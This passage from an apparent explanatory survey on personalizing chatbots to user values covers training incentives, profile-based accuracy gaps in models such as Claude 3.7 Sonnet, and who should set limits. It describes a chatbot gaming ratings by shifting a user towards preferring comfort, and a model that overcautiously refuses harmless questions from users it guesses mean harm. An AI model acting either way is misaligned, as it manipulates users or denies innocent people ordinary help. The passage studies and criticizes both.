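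Two candid answers earn ratings of 6 + 6 = 12, and two comforting ones earn 4 + 9 = 13, so training favours the comforting answers. If the user's preferences were fixed, the comforting answers would earn only 4 + 4 = 8, and training would favour the candid ones. The developers never intended to change him, but they treated his second rating as if it came from the same preferences as his first.

They could try scoring both days by a single set of preferences.

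| Preferences used for scoring | Two candid answers | Two comforting answers |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences on each day | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| His original preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| His final preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Using his original preferences prevents the manipulation. But the same rule would hold user 2 to her wish for comfort even after she had thought it over and decided she needed candour. Using his final preferences makes the manipulation look even better. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either allows influence people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

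Planning only one answer ahead helps somewhat. In this example, a chatbot that considered only the first day would choose the candid answer, which earns 6 instead of 4. But if user 1 enjoyed hearing that critics envy him and gave that answer 7, the chatbot would choose it anyway and change him as a side effect.

The argument is mathematical and doesn't show that any current chatbot changes people in order to please them. Many methods in earlier sections learn from past choices, and their formulas contain no reward for changing the user. A company could still create the incentive by testing several versions of a chatbot over months and keeping the one that brings back the most users. AI can clearly have some influence, since its effect on opinions in the 2026 persuasion experiments was still detectable months later. But those opinions were about particular policies, and broad values may be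 harder to change.

The best reply is that people often want to change. A good teacher changes what a student enjoys reading, and an assistant that could never influence anyone would be a poor adviser. A change is acceptable if the person would approve of it knowing how it happened. Dated copies of a written profile would help them judge. If an entry changed from "wants an honest assessment" to "prefers encouragement" in March, they could check what the chatbot had told them in February.

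### Different treatment for different profiles

A model may also give someone a worse answer because of an accurate profile. The model associates the kind of person the profile suggests with certain feelings or abilities, and that association changes an answer that should be the same for everyone. This is a different problem from inferring some users' values less accurately than others'. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to check them.

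In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he gets an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy regardless of who the user is. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, then added a user profile to the model's memory. They wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles, one describing a user with money and good connections and the other a user with few resources and more obstacles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

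| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

User profiles significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by one to five points, and Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate for disadvantaged ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, adding any profile lowered accuracy far more than switching from the advantaged profile to the disadvantaged one. The irrelevant information seems to have interfered with their answers, whoever the user was.

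In a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 gave significantly worse recommendations to women and non-binary users than to men. These experiments used profiles of social position and demographics, so they are only indirect evidence about value profiles. But a list of someone's values can hint at the same facts. For example, "puts financial security before everything" may suggest that the user is short of money.

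Training can reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples that favoured correct answers in which the model identified the user's persona as irrelevant. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap went from 5.5 points to 2.3 in the opposite direction. Both models also became slightly worse at following instructions.

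A simpler remedy is to leave the profile out when it is irrelevant to the question, but models are poor at judging when it is. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of 40 to 90 per cent between mainstream models and people on tasks that require deciding whether and how to use a remembered preference.

Some differences in treatment are fair. A tax lawyer and a student filing their first return need different explanations of the same rule. Developers could send the model the same question with many user profiles and check that the facts, warnings and available options stay the same while the wording changes.

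### Who should set the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue for personalization within limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They expect personalization to make models more useful, give people more control and serve groups whose preferences are lost when everyone's are averaged. They also warn that it could make people dependent on a model, reinforce their biases and polarize society. They propose three levels of rules. Laws would forbid some outputs for everyone, companies would add restrictions and requirements for their own products, and users could adjust whatever remained.

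This settles who makes each decision but not what they should decide. A government might use its level to ban criticism of itself, and a company that earns more when users come back has a reason to allow flattery. Companies therefore shouldn't be the only ones responsible for protecting users against flattery, and outside researchers need enough access to test whether a profile changes a model's factual answers.

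A harder case arises when a user's values support harm to others. Suppose a landlord, Victor, ranks tradition and security high and distrusts people of other religions. He asks for a letter telling a Muslim couple that his empty flat is no longer available. The letter would fit his values, but it would harm the couple, who never agreed to his priorities. The chatbot should refuse and say why, but it can still help him draw up fair checks to apply to every applicant. Street notes that there may be cases where a model should thwart a user's goals even though it has inferred them correctly.

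A model that refuses Victor should do so because of his request, not his profile. Street imagines a model that infers a user's malicious intent and withholds something as ordinary as which knot is hardest to untie. Suppose one user in 1,000 means harm, and a system detects 90 per cent of these users but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. For every 1,000 users, it would flag about one who means harm and ten who don't. Refusing to answer harmless questions from everyone it flagged would punish many innocent people for a model's guess about their character.

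Critics of such limits can fairly reply that a single standard for everyone also imposes values. In Liscio and colleagues' experiments, unsteered models leaned towards universalism and self-direction, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that people who put achievement or dominance first were harder to serve. A user who puts duty to her parents before personal freedom may find that a standard chatbot keeps advising her to put herself first. She would not consider that advice neutral, even if its developers do. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about persuasion, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

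A common standard has the advantage that anyone can test it and criticize it in public, whereas nobody outside the company can see how a chatbot treats each of a million users. It is also easier to defend for some questions than others. Whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on the user's values, and neither does the couple's right to be considered for Victor's flat. But how candid a chatbot should be about a user's novel is much more clearly up to the user.

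Many requests fall between these cases. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's example of the six-month residency, the user's values favour going, but three older neighbours rely on the user for their medicine. No law forbids leaving, and a chatbot that insisted the user stay would be imposing its developers' priorities. The chatbot could recommend the residency and still ask who will deliver the medicine.
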